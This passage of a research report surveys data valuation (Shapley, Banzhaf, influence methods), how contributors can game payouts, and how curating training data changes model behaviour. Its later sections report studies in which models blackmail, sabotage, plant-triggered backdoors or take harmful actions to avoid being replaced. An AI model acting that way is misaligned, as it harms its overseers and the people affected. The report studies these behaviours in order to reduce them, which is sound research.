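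log π₀(y) + Σᵢ [log πᵢ(y) − log π₀(y)],

where the sum covers the sources in S, π₀ is the original model and πᵢ is the model trained only on source i. For example, suppose the original model gives answer A a log-probability 1 lower than answer B. Training on one source alone raises A by 1.5 relative to B, and training on another raises it by 1. After training on both, A should be ahead by 1.5.

The method needs one training run per source, so nine sources take 9 runs instead of the 511 needed for exact values. Tamine and colleagues tested it on nine parts of UltraFeedback, a collection of preference data, with four models, the largest being Phi-3.5-mini at 3.8 billion parameters. They compared the predicted scores with those of models trained on three, six or all nine sources. The discrepancies were never more than twice the difference between repeated runs of the same training. Most of the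 tests used IPO, a close relative of DPO, and only the two smallest models were tested with DPO itself. The proof requires a finite optimum, which DPO lacks when one answer is always preferred, because its loss keeps falling as the gap between the answers grows.

The formula can score existing answers, but it doesn't produce a model that can write new ones. To calculate the Shapley values, the researchers generated 16 short answers per prompt with the original model, then used the formula to predict which one each set of sources would favor. A source that taught the model to give a new kind of answer would get no credit. Developers also usually mix their sources instead of training on them one after another. With all nine sources included, the two procedures disagreed on which answer was better for 3% of test pairs for the smallest model.

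Model merging works for other kinds of fine-tuning. Alipour and Amiri (2026), in *Efficient Decentralized Multi-task Dataset Valuation via Model Merging*, have each seller fine-tune a copy of the same model on its own data. If θ₀ are the original parameters and θᵢ are those of seller i's copy, a stand-in for a model trained on the data of all the sellers in S is

θ₀ + α Σᵢ (θᵢ − θ₀),

where α is a scaling factor. Testing each merged model takes the place of training one. The sellers can keep their data private, and a cryptographic protocol also hides their individual models from the buyer.

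In a test with nine text datasets and Flan-T5-small, which has about 80 million parameters, merging ranked about 87% of seller pairs in the same order as the exact Shapley values when the buyer cared about three tasks. The theoretical limit on the error grows with the square of the number of sellers. Shrinking α as sellers join avoids this quadratic growth but can make the merged models worse. For both preference tuning and merging, developers with too many sources to evaluate every subset can evaluate random orderings of the sources instead, without training more models.

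### What is feasible in 2026

| Contributors | Model size | What is feasible | What researchers have shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 10 sources | Small enough to train hundreds of times | Exact values, with one model per subset | Fine-tuning with about 80 million parameters |
| About 10 sources of preference data | Billions of parameters | Approximate values from one run per source | Up to 3.8 billion parameters with IPO, but only 0.5 billion with DPO |
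| About 10 sources for other fine-tuning | Probably billions of parameters | Approximate values from merged models | About 80 million parameters for text |
| Dozens of sources | A small stand-in | Rough values from random orders | The values describe the stand-in |
| Thousands of fine-tuning examples | 7 billion parameters | Approximate values without repeated fine-tuning | Short classification tasks only |
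| Millions of examples | A nearest-neighbor stand-in | Exact values | Up to 10 million examples, but no language model |
| Millions of pretraining documents or more | Potentially any size, if the developer calculates the values during training | In-Run values for one run | 124 million parameters and about 320,000 ranked sequences |
| Thousands of documents or more | Any language model | No exact or precisely sampled values based on retraining | None |

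## Are the values stable enough to act on?

Individual data values are usually too unstable to use for setting an author's pay or deciding which documents a developer must disclose. They are often good enough to help choose which documents to inspect, and sometimes which ones to train on. The values can change when a developer repeats the training, measures performance differently or receives extra copies of a document, and even exact values can poorly predict which documents work well together. Most of the evidence comes from small classifiers trained on at most a few thousand examples, because testing stability takes many more training runs than computing the values once.

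### Repeating the training

Two training runs on the same documents differ by chance unless they use the same random seed, the number that fixes choices such as the order of the data. The utility of every training set is therefore noisy, and a data value is a small difference between these noisy utilities.

Wang and Jia measured the effect on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labeled photographs. They computed the values five times, changing only the random seed. For 20 of the images, the average rank correlation between runs was 0.038 for the Shapley value and 0.001 for the leave-one-out effect, so the rankings were almost unrelated. At every cutoff up to the top 50%, fewer than 10% of the top images stayed at the top in all five runs, and the same was true at the bottom. If the rankings were random, about 6% of the top half would stay in the top half in all five runs.

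One solution is to average each set's utility over many training runs, but that multiplies an already large amount of computation. Wang and Jia instead recommend the Banzhaf value, whose rankings of the same 20 images had an average correlation of 0.856. The difference arises because the Banzhaf value gives all 524,288 comparisons the same tiny weight, whereas the Shapley formula, with 20 images, gives a weight of 1/20 to the single comparison between the full set and the full set without the image. Noise in those two models can therefore noticeably change the Shapley result.

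Their theoretical argument uses a "safety margin". Suppose that, at every set size, one image adds at least τ more utility than another on average. The safety margin is the smallest total error in the measured utilities that could reverse the two images' order, where total error is the square root of the sum of squared errors over all sets. For n images, the margin is τ for leave-one-out and 2^(n/2 − 1) τ for Banzhaf. With 20 images, it is 512τ for Banzhaf and about 13τ for Shapley. But total error grows with the number of sets. If the typical error per set is s, the total over about a million sets is 1,024s. Banzhaf is therefore guaranteed to give the right order if s is below τ/2, and Shapley only if s is below about τ/80.

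This is a worst-case guarantee, so it allows for errors in the most damaging pattern. It also covers only the order of the values, and a stable order isn't always the most useful one. In another experiment, Wang and Jia mislabeled 10% of the examples in each of 13 datasets and flagged the 10% with the lowest values. On CIFAR-10, Banzhaf caught 22% of the mislabeled images and Shapley 15%, compared with 10% for random guessing. On a fraud dataset, Shapley caught 65% and Banzhaf 47%.

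Influence scores based on gradients can be unstable too. *f-INE* (2025) found them inconsistent across training runs and proposes replacing the single score with a statistical test that compares the distribution of gradient similarities to a test example with and without a given training example. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) studied reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own attempts at a task. In three runs with identical settings, a score based on the gradient's size identified the relevant attempts better than chance in the first and third runs, and a score based on its direction did so in the second and third. When the researchers generated new attempts from the second model, the direction score's result fell from 0.624 to 0.526, where 0.5 is chance.

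Some rankings are more stable. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) ranked training samples by their influence on induction heads, the parts of a language model that continue repeated sequences. The rankings stayed highly consistent when the random seed changed. A narrow mechanism that depends on a recognizable kind of text may be easier to trace to particular training samples than overall accuracy is.

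### Changing the measure of performance

Averaging over more runs doesn't help when people disagree about the utility function. For example, the Shapley formula includes very small training sets, and someone has to decide what those are worth. In the example with two copies, A and A′, and a different document, B, all three documents have a value of 30. Suppose the developer decides that one document is too little to train on and assigns every one-document set a utility of zero. The values become 25 for A, 25 for A′ and 40 for B, although the model trained on all three is the same as before.

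*Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* tested on real data how payouts change with the minimum training set size below which a model is treated as untrained. The minimum ranged from zero to 10% of the data. In a credit dataset, the difference in payout between the best and worst minimum was about five times the average payout for the median person, and about 15 times for some people.

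The paper also tested a filter that removes the lowest-valued 10% of the data. For between 2% and 5% of all records, a design choice determined whether the filter removed or kept them. In a dataset of 1,000 records, the filter would remove 100. Between 20 and 50 records would be removed or kept depending on that choice, and at least 50 would be removed in every case.

A developer that wants to favor certain contributors can exploit this choice with little extra computation, because it can often reuse the models it trained for one set of values to find the minimum size that pays those contributors most. The leave-one-out effect can't be manipulated this way because it doesn't use small sets, but it was also the least stable score when Wang and Jia changed the seed.

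The choice of test metric can matter even more. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-Based Data Valuation*, trained a simple classifier on 100 examples from each of eight datasets. They valued the examples by accuracy and then by F1 score, which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases the model finds. Both valuations used the same training procedure and the same random orders, so only the metric changed. The table gives the rank correlation between the two sets of values for six of the datasets:

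| Dataset | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|
| Breast | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Wind | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Pol | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 2DPlanes | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Titanic | −0.19 | 0.94 |
| Credit | −0.47 | 0.87 |

A correlation of −0.47 means that almost three quarters of all pairs of examples switched order. On the credit data, the two metrics' top-ten lists by Shapley value shared fewer than two examples on average. Banzhaf values were usually more stable, but an exception was the CPU dataset, where the correlation between rankings based on accuracy and rankings based on the model's loss was −0.53 for Banzhaf and 0.55 for Shapley.

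Changing the type of model had a smaller effect. Tamine and colleagues compared the simple classifier with a small neural network on four datasets, using accuracy as the metric for both. The average correlation between the two models' Shapley rankings ranged from 0.62 to 0.82. Values computed on a simpler stand-in model may therefore only partly apply to the model a developer wants to build.

Tamine and colleagues suggest calculating how far priorities can shift before the ranking changes. This requires no further training, because semivalues are additive across tests. In the earlier example, the medicine leaflet ranks above the pharmacist's transcript until the question about the unknown medicine counts about 1.5 times as much as the other question. A developer who thinks the right ratio is between 1 and 2 shouldn't rely on either ranking.

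### Choosing documents that work well together

Even with exact values and an agreed utility function, the documents with the highest Shapley values may not form the best training set. A, A′ and B each have a value of 30. Training on A and B gives a utility of 90, while training on A and A′ gives only 60, even though both pairs have the same total value. Three unrelated documents that each add 30 would also have values of 30, but every pair of them would be equally good.

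Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*, give an equivalent example and prove that, for any list of Shapley values and any two different sets of documents, one utility function with those values makes the first set at least as good and another makes the second set better. With 20 documents, the Shapley formula condenses a utility function's 1,048,575 numbers, one for each non-empty set, into 20 values, which means that many different utility functions must produce the same values.

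A selection rule that uses only the values has to treat these two cases alike. If it chooses the first set with probability p, it is right with probability p in one case and 1 − p in the other. Its average accuracy across the two cases is therefore always 1/2, the same as a coin toss. The result also applies to the leave-one-out effect and the Banzhaf value.

The proof covers every possible utility function, including many that no learning algorithm would produce. Wang and colleagues also prove that Shapley values select the best set when the data consists of good and bad examples, as long as replacing a bad example with a good one never makes the model worse. This helps explain why the values can be useful for finding mislabeled data. They are less reliable for choosing among good documents, where the main issue is often overlap.

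*Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, from May 2026, identifies utility functions for which the values do help with selection. Accuracy on a whole test set is a poor utility function because it averages over questions that call for different documents. The paper's method, NASH, values the documents separately for each test question. It assumes that if adding a document can turn a wrong answer to a question into a right one, adding it never turns a right answer to that question into a wrong one. Under this assumption, the sum of the documents' values for a question is a good indicator of whether a model trained on those documents will answer it correctly.

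NASH then combines the questions' totals so that covering the same question repeatedly gives diminishing returns. Suppose it adds the square roots of the totals, and that A and A′ each have a value of 30 for one question and B has 30 for another. A and A′ together score √60, or about 7.7, while A and B score √30 + √30, or about 11, so the method chooses the better pair, A and B.

In the paper's experiments, NASH substantially improved selection and added little computing time, since the same trained models can provide the values for every question. The consistency assumption rarely failed in the classification tasks the researchers checked, but it is harder to apply to a language model's long answers, which are often partly right. NASH also needs a separate value for each document on each question, so it doesn't make a single overall score more informative.

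### Copies and false identities

Contributors can also change the values on purpose. If the owner of A′ submits a second copy, the three copies share the 60 points equally. The owner's total rises from 30 to 40, A's value falls from 30 to 20, and the model does not improve. With nine copies, the owner would get 54. *A Marketplace for Data* (2018) describes a similar case, in which a seller raises its share from a half to two thirds by copying its data, and concludes that Shapley fairness is inadequate for goods that anyone can copy freely.

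Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, prove that copying a document never lowers its owner's total Shapley value if documents add less to larger training sets and a copy adds nothing when the original is already there. An owner with two copies has two chances to arrive early in the random order used to calculate Shapley values, when there is more to add. In one of their examples, a player adds an average of 3 when it arrives first, 2 when second and 1 when third. Its Shapley value is 2, and one extra copy raises its total to 7/3.

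*Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) tested the effect of copying data when two parties pooled images of handwritten digits. When the utility was accuracy, each copy raised the copying party's total value and lowered the honest party's. A redesigned utility function removed this advantage and gave both parties the same total.

The Banzhaf value also removes the direct reward for copying. Han and colleagues show that a first extra copy leaves the owner's total unchanged, and further copies reduce it. But copying can still hurt other owners. In the example, a second copy of A′ leaves its owner with 30 points and cuts A from 30 to 15. The values then add up to only 75 of the 90 points. If the developer scales them up to pay out all 90, the owner of A′ gets 36, so copying is profitable again.

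A data owner can increase its share without copying anything, by splitting its data across accounts. Suppose two sellers' datasets are worth 1 together and nothing apart, so the Shapley value gives each seller 1/2. If one seller splits its data into two essential parts and registers them under different names, each of the three accounts gets 1/3, and that seller gets 2/3 in total. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) uses this example to prove that no rule can give every account its exact Shapley value and also remove the incentive to create extra accounts. The group rule from Lee and colleagues protects against regrouping a fixed set of documents, but not against adding copies or paraphrases.

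Burnat and Davidson propose grouping similar documents before valuing them. Each group counts as one player in the calculation, represented by one standard version of its content, and its members divide the group's value. They tested this in a simulated market with eight providers. Under the ordinary Shapley value, a provider who copied data and spread it over several accounts earned 1.74 times its honest payment. Grouping reduced this to 0.96 times, for both exact and near-copies. Grouping did not stop a provider who split its data without copying from earning 1.61 times its honest payment, because there were no similar documents to group.

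This protection depends on good evidence about both similarity and ownership. If the developer divides a group's value equally among accounts, the owner of A′ can still get 40 of the 60 points by registering the second copy under another name. Mistaken grouping can also be worse than no grouping. When the simulation wrongly linked unrelated data at a rate of 40% and divided each group's value equally among accounts, the cheating provider earned 2.46 times its honest payment. The right similarity threshold varied by type of data, with strict thresholds working for images but sometimes missing near-copies in news text. And if most documents are unique, grouping hardly reduces the number of players, so the values still take a lot of computation.

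### How much error is tolerable?

Developers can tolerate a lot of error when debugging, because a person checks each suspicious document before acting and a false lead wastes only a little time. On CIFAR-10, 22% of the images that Banzhaf flagged were mislabeled, about twice the share in a random sample. But the same search missed 78% of the mislabeled images, so it couldn't establish that a dataset was clean.

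Curation requires more accurate values, but only for the selected set as a whole. Wang and Jia trained models that drew high-valued examples more often. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy from 60.9% to 64.2% with Banzhaf values and to 63.5% with Shapley values. On a dataset of clothing images, accuracy with Shapley values was 58.1%, slightly below the 58.6% from ordinary training. A developer can catch such failures by training a model on the selected documents and testing it before committing to the selection. The developer can also remove only documents that rank near the bottom with several seeds and under every reasonable utility function.

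Payments need accurate values for each contributor, because an error in one author's favor doesn't compensate another. If the random noise in a valuation is as large as the value itself, reducing it to 10% of the value takes 100 repetitions of the full calculation. Wang and Jia found even more noise than that. A publisher with thousands of documents would be better protected than a single author, because independent errors partly cancel in the total. However, the choice of utility function can cause errors that all point in the same direction, which more repetitions don't reduce. The credit example suggests that this choice alone can change a person's payment by several times the average. It is therefore hard at present to justify paying for individual documents by their measured value. Payments to a few large sources are more defensible if the parties agree on the utility function before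 seeing the results and the values hold up when someone else repeats the calculation.

Legal duties leave the least room for error, because a regulator must be able to check compliance. If a law required disclosure of the most influential 10% of documents, two honest developers with the same data could produce very different lists, and a dishonest one could search for a utility function that left out an embarrassing source. Facts such as a document's source and how many times a developer trained on it don't depend on the seed or the utility function, so they are a much firmer basis for a legal duty.

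## Can developers change behavior by curating a small set of documents?

Developers can change a model's behavior substantially by adding or rewriting documents, but deleting the documents that seem responsible for a behavior often does little. The curated sets are usually small only as a share of the training data. They range from a few million tokens in fine-tuning to several billion in pretraining, far more than the 250 documents Souly and colleagues needed to plant a response to a trigger phrase.

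### Adding documents

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether training text about AI affects how a model behaves as an AI assistant. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the tokens, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The AI systems behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's. The team gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. In one, an AI designs its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the designing AI's own goals.

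The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training:

| Training text | Scenarios the synthetic documents covered | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary, without most discussion of AI | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus documents about misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The good examples also worked in scenarios that no synthetic document covered, while the bad examples had no effect there. After identical post-training, the model trained on bad examples chose misaligned actions less often than the one trained on ordinary text. The good examples still helped after post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on them chose misaligned actions 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text.

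That one percent, however, was about 7.5 million documents and 5.5 billion tokens, because the team generated about 2,800 good documents for each of 2,671 scenarios. Developers need fewer documents if they add them later. When the team added only 500 million tokens of good examples, just after midtraining, the rate after post-training was 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when it added ten times as much throughout training.

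Filtering out about 9% of the pretraining text helped less than adding 1% in good examples of AI behavior. Tice and colleagues point out that their good examples often show an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it, whereas the filtered model had seen almost no examples of an AI in that situation. But the models were tested on choosing between two written options, which is much simpler than acting as an agent, and they were too small to act as agents. The team trained each model only once, and the good examples lowered average scores on seven capability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points.

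Anthropic changed behavior with far less text by adding it in fine-tuning. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested the company's Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They then trained it on different sets of example responses:

| Added training examples | Tokens | Average misalignment rate |
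|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Situations like those in the test, where the model behaves well | About 30 million | 15% |
| Similar situations, where the model also reasons about ethics | About 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice examples differ considerably from the test because the user has the dilemma and the model only talks it through. Still, 3 million tokens of them improved the test result as much as 85 million tokens of test-like examples. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader assessment of misaligned behavior. Training on test-like situations is riskier because it can improve the test result without fixing the underlying problem, which then becomes harder to detect.

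In another experiment, the team trained a model on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, and on fictional stories about well-behaved AI. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. The researchers don't know which features of the stories mattered. They thought it was important that the characters manage their emotions well, but say any stories about kind and ethical AI might work.

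### Deleting documents

Adding a few million tokens can suppress a behavior, but deleting the examples that cause it may not. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (July 2026), Rosser and Lee reported that deletion mostly failed for OLMo 3 7B. They fine-tuned the midtrained model on 25,000 example responses, a 1% sample of the data its developers used for fine-tuning. They targeted habits that appeared after fine-tuning, including using bold type, presenting both sides of an issue, leaning liberal, telling upset users that their feelings are valid, and refusing requests.

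For each habit, the researchers ranked the 25,000 examples by how much each seemed to contribute to it. They ranked them with EK-FAC, two methods based on the model's internal activations, and a language-model judge that read every example. They then deleted the top 10% or 25%, retrained the model, and compared the result with that of deleting the same number at random.

Targeted deletion was generally no better than random deletion, whichever method the researchers used. The main exception was refusal, which decreased when they deleted the top-ranked examples and returned when they added those examples to a training set of coding problems. Training only on coding problems or only on reasoning problems was often enough to produce the other habits. When the researchers removed every bold marker from the training text, the model still used bold type in as many answers as before.

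To check that their methods could work at all, they also tested them on a problem with a known source. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Each method then chose 6,000 examples to delete:

| Method | Risky examples deleted | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
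| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Activation differences | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0% |

EK-FAC barely beat random deletion, and with 800 answers per model, the gap is only about one standard error, so it could easily be chance. EK-FAC found 71% of the risky examples, but the 1,751 it missed still made up 29% of the remaining data. The judge had an easier task than usual, since risky financial advice is easy to recognize when read. Still, the judge's success makes it less likely that the failures on ordinary habits came only from poor ranking.

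Rosser and Lee's best guess is that most of these habits belong to a general assistant character, which the model began to learn in midtraining and which almost any fine-tuning brings out. To test this, they cut off answers from the developers' own fine-tuned model just before the habit appeared and had the midtrained model continue them. It usually showed the same habit. Only refusal and validating feelings seemed to be new in fine-tuning. Yet targeted deletion had little effect on validating feelings, so this explanation can't account for every failure.

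Readers of the post raised several objections. One quickly repeated the bold-type experiment with an AI's help and found that removing bold from the right examples did reduce the model's use of it. Before fine-tuning, the model in that attempt used bold in 69% of its answers, compared with 29% in the original experiment, though different test questions might explain the gap. Another reader noted that OLMo's midtraining data resembles its fine-tuning data, so deleting a fine-tuning example may leave many similar midtraining texts in place.

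The researchers replied that they had repeated key experiments on a version with no midtraining. It developed mostly the same habits after longer fine-tuning, but training it on a single subject reproduced them less fully, which suggests that midtraining explains part of the result. Only 49% of their fine-tuned model's answers showed any sign of assistant-like behavior on their scale, compared with 98% for the developers' version. The researchers agree that their findings don't apply to filtering pretraining data.

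### When deletion works

Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri had more success with a specific problem in an earlier model, OLMo 2 7B. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), they report that training on preferred and rejected answers made the model comply with harmful requests it had previously refused. This happened only when the request included a formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words.

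Researchers represented compliance with harmful requests as a direction in a model's internal activations, the average difference between complying and refusing. For each training pair, they calculated the difference in activations between the preferred and rejected answers, then ranked the pairs by how closely this difference matched that direction. Deleting the top 30,000 of 378,000 pairs and retraining cut the rate of harmful answers by 63%. The highest-ranked pairs were plausible causes because the preferred answer complied with a questionable request and the rejected one refused. Once they had computed the direction, scoring the whole dataset cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for a language-model judge.

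*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) combines such directions with influence functions. Standard influence functions often favor training examples that share an answer's wording. For an answer about violent revenge that also mentioned privacy and free speech, they highlighted text about law and tax relief. Concept Influence instead measures how much each example affects the activation of a chosen concept, such as malice. For the same answer, it highlighted text about criminality and oppression.

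Tests of Concept Influence used four fine-tuning datasets in which half of the examples were bad. Deleting the examples that Concept Influence ranked highest reduced malicious answers more than deleting those that standard influence functions ranked highest. Training on only the top 10% to 20% could also make a model more malicious than training on the full set. For insecure code, the malice score rose from about 1 to roughly 10 out of 100.

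The team also fine-tuned a model on OpenAssistant, a collection of real conversations of which 2% to 3% are toxic. Training on all the data raised the model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its malice score from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the safest 5% gave the same instruction score and a malice score of 0.8. The team ranked the examples with a simpler method that only measures how strongly each one activates the malice direction, and it ran 20 times as fast as Concept Influence. This is a good result for such a small set, although even the full dataset did little harm.

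A judge that reads training examples can miss harmful ones that look innocent. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) deleted the 20% of examples in Tulu 3, an open fine-tuning dataset of 939,343 examples, whose gradients most resembled those of unsafe answers. They then attacked the retrained models with strings of characters optimized to make them comply with harmful requests. For a small Qwen model, the attack succeeded 37% of the time, compared with 47.7% after training on the full dataset. Deleting the 20% that a language-model judge rated worst lowered the success rate only to 47.3%.

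This reverses the order in Rosser and Lee's test, probably because a judge can recognize reckless financial advice but not the effect of an ordinary-looking example. The deleted examples included disproportionately many failed computer programs and simple arithmetic stories, though Reddy and colleagues stress that they haven't shown that these features are the cause. They work at DatologyAI, a data-curation company, so they have a commercial interest in the result. Their method used plain gradient similarity, without the curvature correction in EK-FAC.

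The deleted 20% amounted to almost 188,000 examples, but far fewer can do damage when a developer fine-tunes a model only on them. Reddy and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which He and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 100 harmless-looking examples, chosen because their gradients resembled those of harmful ones. Attacks then succeeded more than 70% of the time, compared with 13% after training on 100 random examples.

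Filtering may work better for removing knowledge than for removing habits, because a model can't easily learn a specialized technical subject from unrelated text. Tice and colleagues cite two 2025 studies in which strict filtering of pretraining data left models with very little knowledge of the targeted topics.

Hacking is harder to isolate because it draws on general programming skill. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data before publishing the model's weights. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still far above its predecessor's 33%. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the new model has the same base as its predecessor and differs mainly in post-training. Moonshot therefore probably filtered only the post-training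 data and left whatever the base model had learned about hacking in pretraining.

### Rewriting the same examples

Developers can use an influence ranking to do more than delete examples. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, compared several changes to the same fine-tuning examples in four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They studied abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They ranked the examples by influence using EK-FAC and selected 2.5% of the dataset from each end of the ranking. They then deleted the selected examples, doubled their weight, or kept the instructions and replaced the responses. Every retrained model started from the same parameters and used the same data order.

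Deleting the selected examples or giving them extra weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting their responses to abstain made the models abstain more often, and rewriting them to give an answer made the models abstain less often. Both effects were larger than those of rewriting random examples.

The team then repeated the experiment for refusal of harmful requests in OLMo 2 7B. Higher scores in the table are better. The first two tests use harmful requests, and the third checks whether the model still answers harmless ones:

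| Change to 2.5% of the examples | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | XSTest (harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2 | 84.1 | 51.6 |
| Delete those predicted to weaken refusal | 78.4 | 82.5 | 51.6 |
| Double the weight of those predicted to strengthen refusal | 77.9 | 81.6 | 53.6 |
| Rewrite those predicted to strengthen refusal, so that they refuse | 88.0 | 85.9 | 25.2 |
| Rewrite random examples, so that they refuse | 79.5 | 84.4 | 50.4 |
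| Rewrite those predicted to strengthen refusal, so that they comply | 33.4 | 41.6 | 25.2 |
| Rewrite random examples, so that they comply | 34.6 | 63.1 | 44.4 |

Rewriting the selected examples to refuse made the model safer but too cautious, halving its score on harmless requests. Rewriting random examples to refuse had almost no effect, so the choice of examples clearly mattered. The choice mattered less for weakening refusal. On WildJailbreak, rewriting random examples to comply did nearly as much damage as rewriting the selected ones.

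Rewriting an example has a stronger effect than deleting it because rewriting replaces one training signal with another. Suppose an example's original response pushes the model toward refusal by 0.1 units and an explicit refusal would push it by 2. Deleting the example changes the total by −0.1, while rewriting it changes the total by 1.9. Similarly, Luo and colleagues found that rewriting responses to abstain shifted their influence scores strongly toward abstention, and examples that had counted against abstention now counted in favor of it. Rewriting is thus partly a way of adding documents that all support the same behavior, as planted documents do.

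Xiao and Aranguri's results fit this explanation. Deleting the 30,000 pairs reduced harmful answers by 63%, while swapping the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs reduced them by 78%, with a small loss in mathematical ability.

The quality of the new responses matters too. In the last step of preparing Anthropic's advice examples, Claude rewrote each response to follow the constitution more closely. Without that step, the misalignment rate after training was 19% instead of 1%, hardly better than the original 22%. The number of examples is therefore a poor predictor of how well a curated set will work.

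### Few documents or many?

Some behaviors are spread across so many training examples that no short list contains them. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often OLMo 3 7B gives up a correct answer when the user objects. Preference training raised the rate from 12% to 32%, yet none of the roughly 260,000 training pairs seemed to show this behavior. Only 11 included a user correcting a fact, and in those the user was usually pointing out something the model had missed.

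The researchers deleted up to 60,000 pairs using Xiao and Aranguri's method, but this had only a weak effect. If every pair had contributed equally, 77% of the signal would have remained.

The cause was a systematic difference between the models that wrote the answers. In almost half of the pairs, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the preferred answer and a small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the rejected answer. The large model gave in to users 22.5 times as often. Preference training in effect rewards an answer y by

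ln(p_C(y) / p_R(y)),

where p_C and p_R are the probabilities that the writers of the preferred and rejected answers would give it. The student model therefore learns whatever distinguishes the two writers, including traits that are invisible in any single pair.

Training only on these pairs produced a rate of 35%. When the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers, the rate fell to 0.6%, lower than before preference training. They also trained 15 models with different pairs of writers. The logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' rates explained 76% of the variation in how often the trained models gave in.

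These results suggest that a behavior depends on relatively few documents when only those documents cover the situation where it appears and nothing else in training produces it. Refusal in OLMo 3 and compliance with harmful formatted requests in OLMo 2 roughly fit this description. Deleting a few documents is unlikely to remove a behavior if earlier training already established it or if almost every example contributes a little to it.

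Before ranking training examples in detail, a developer can check whether a behavior depends on a few of them by training on a small, unrelated part of the data. If the behavior still appears, as bold type did after training on coding problems, deleting a short list of examples probably won't remove it. Adding documents that demonstrate an alternative may still work, because the developer doesn't need to find the original cause.

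### The developer's own documents

The documents that matter most for a model's behavior may be ones the developer wrote, generated or selected. Twenty language models generated the answers in OLMo 2's preference data. When Xiao and Aranguri removed all the data from the four worst models, harmful answers fell by 84%, more than when they deleted the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs. The developer's choice of models was apparently a better target than individual documents.

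A developer's documents can also change what a model learns from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on different sets of synthetic documents. One set attributed certain cheese preferences to a belief in affordability, and the other attributed the same preferences to pro-American values. They then trained both copies on the same conversations about cheese. Afterward, the copy trained on the affordability documents preferred cheaper options in areas such as art and transportation, while the other took more pro-American positions on political questions.

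The same approach worked for a more serious problem. Li and colleagues tested models as company email agents that could prevent their own replacement by doing something harmful. Training on documents about the desired principles, followed by example conversations, reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% for one 32-billion-parameter model and from 54% to 7% for another. Neither the documents nor the conversations alone reduced the rate nearly as much.

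Outsiders can rarely investigate such documents because most leading developers don't publish them. Ai2, the institute that develops OLMo, publishes the preferred and rejected answers in OLMo's training data, and notes that this allowed researchers to trace increased compliance with harmful requests to individual training examples.

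## What would follow from paying creators by measured influence?

With current methods, most individual creators would receive tiny and unreliable payments. Over many different answers, the payments might also come close to an equal split per document. Paying a few large sources is more practical. The proposed schemes differ mainly in whether the developer pays before training or for each output afterward, and in how they handle measurement error.

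### A royalty on each output

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, propose the Shapley Royalty Share, which divides the revenue from a single output among copyright owners. For an output x, the utility of a group of owners S is

v(S) = log [ p_S(x) / p_∅(x) ],

where p_S(x) is the probability that a model trained with the group's data would produce x, and p_∅(x) is the probability for a model trained only on public-domain data. The developer calculates each owner's Shapley value from these utilities, replaces negative values with zero, and pays the owners in proportion to the results.

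Suppose the public-domain model gives an answer a log-probability of −40. Adding owner A's books raises it to −30, adding B's raises it to −36, and adding both raises it to −28. The utilities are these increases: 10, 4 and 12. A adds 10 if it comes first and 8 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 9, and B's is 3. If a user pays $1 for the answer, A gets 75 cents and B gets 25 cents. A third owner whose text always lowered the log-probability by 2 would get nothing, and the other two shares would stay the same.

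The developer would normally keep part of the dollar. If the developer were treated as another player in the calculation, as Wang and colleagues suggest, it would keep about 53 cents in the example with A and B.

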